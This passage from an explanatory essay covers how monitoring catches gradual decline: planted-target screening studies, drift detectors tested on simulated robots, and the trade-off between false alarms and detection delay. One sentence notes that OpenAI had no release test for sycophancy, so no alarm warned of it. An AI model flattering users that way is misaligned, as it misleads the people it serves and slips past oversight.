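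Planted targets do not always improve sensitivity. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, used simple images to simulate two ways of reading mammograms. In one, two people read every image. In the other, one person read each image, and extra images with known targets raised the share that contained a target from 4% to 44%. The extra targets increased both hits and false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity over double reading. In one of the two experiments, people also took 23 seconds instead of 14 to decide that an image contained no target. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a moderate gain. Chen and Howe note that bursts of frequent targets increased sensitivity in separate studies of baggage screeners and of specialists who check samples for cervical cancer.

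A looser criterion can be worthwhile even if sensitivity stays the same. If 1% of 10,000 items are targets, the earlier observer with a d′ of 2, using the criterion that produces the fewest errors, catches about 10 of the 100 targets and raises 5 false alarms. If planted items make the observer act as though 10% were targets, the observer catches about 46 and raises about 180 false alarms. Each extra target found comes with nearly five more false alarms, which is acceptable when searching for bombs but not for typing errors.

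Planted items also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images with planted items, all from one airport. They judged that 34% had visible flaws, such as a weapon passing through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws may score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

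Since planted items seem to help only with targets that resemble them, an overseer who needs to notice slow decline should practise on slow decline. A study of skin checks offers a model. In *Diagnostic accuracy of patients in performing skin self-examination*, Oliveria, Chau and colleagues photographed patients' skin, then altered existing moles and drew new ones with cosmetic eyeliner. Because the researchers knew what had changed, they could measure how well patients found the changes with and without the photographs. A company could similarly give reviewers some versions of a service that it had made slightly worse and some that it had left alone. It would learn the reviewers' hit rate and false alarm rate for a decline of known size, without exposing users to the worse versions.

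### Automatic monitors

A program can check every output without a lapse in attention, but it also has a detection threshold. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, 2026) studied four simulated walking and running robots. For each robot, Hong trained a model to predict the next sensor readings from the current readings and the robot's action. Partway through each run, the robot's velocity readings began to drift from their true values at a steady rate. Three kinds of detector checked for unusually large or variable prediction errors.

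As the drift rate increased, the share of runs in which a detector fired rose steeply from about 0% to 100%. Below a threshold rate, the detectors did not distinguish the drift from normal variation. The threshold depended on the robot and on the detector's settings. For one robot, it ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 units per step. The size of the prediction model hardly affected the threshold.

A longer run would probably have exposed slower drifts, because the detectors compared prediction errors with a fixed record from before the drift. The drift lasted at most 700 steps, so at 0.0003 units per step the readings were off by only about 0.2 units when the run ended.

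Hong also tested errors that swung back and forth around zero, and no detector detected them. Hong regards this as a basic limit of monitoring based on prediction errors. But the largest swing was only 0.5 units, about what a steady drift of 0.0007 units per step would reach by the end of the run. The swings may have gone undetected partly because they were small.

A detector can work but still respond too late, as happened with the one-legged robot Hopper. When its readings drifted by 0.05 units per step, Hopper fell after an average of 25 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of evidence. Hopper was fragile even with almost no drift, falling in about half of its runs. A monitor for a fragile system therefore has to be fast as well as sensitive, but a faster monitor has less evidence for each decision.

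On another robot, Walker2d, the detectors gave false alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with practically no drift. CUSUM did even worse in Hong's experiments, with false alarms in more than 95% of runs without drift. CUSUM assumes that normal variation stays the same over time, but the pattern of variation in the prediction errors changed even when the sensors worked properly. The chart of loading times would have a similar problem if pages always slowed down in December because more people were shopping.

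A monitor can't detect a decline in something it doesn't measure, even with better statistics. OpenAI, for instance, had no release test for sycophancy, so no automatic alarm could have warned of it. Someone first has to suspect that a quality might decline and find a way to measure it. In a blind comparison, however, a reviewer who reads both answers may notice a difference that nobody thought to measure.

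### The cost of false alarms

Most of these remedies produce more false alarms when people use them to catch smaller declines, and the false alarms add up as a company watches more qualities. If a company keeps 20 charts like the one for loading times, and each quality really declines once every ten years on average, the company has a real decline about every 26 weeks. The table shows the effect of raising the charts' signal limit from 80 to 100.

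| Limit | Average delay in detecting a decline | False alarms from all 20 charts | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 weeks | one every 17 weeks | 39% |
| 100 | 10 weeks | one every 46 weeks | 64% |

With the lower limit, most alarms are false, even though each chart raises a false alarm less than once every six years. Waiting two more weeks makes most alarms real. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much harm the decline does in that time.

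False alarms take time to investigate and can make people distrust the next alarm. That distrust may outlast its cause, as it did in experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. However, people may react differently to an alarm they can check.

Checking an alarm before acting on it reduces the problem. If the company followed every alarm at the lower limit with 50 blind comparisons, and these worked as well as in the earlier example, about 95% of the alarms they confirmed would be real. With about five alarms a year, this would take about 250 comparisons a year.
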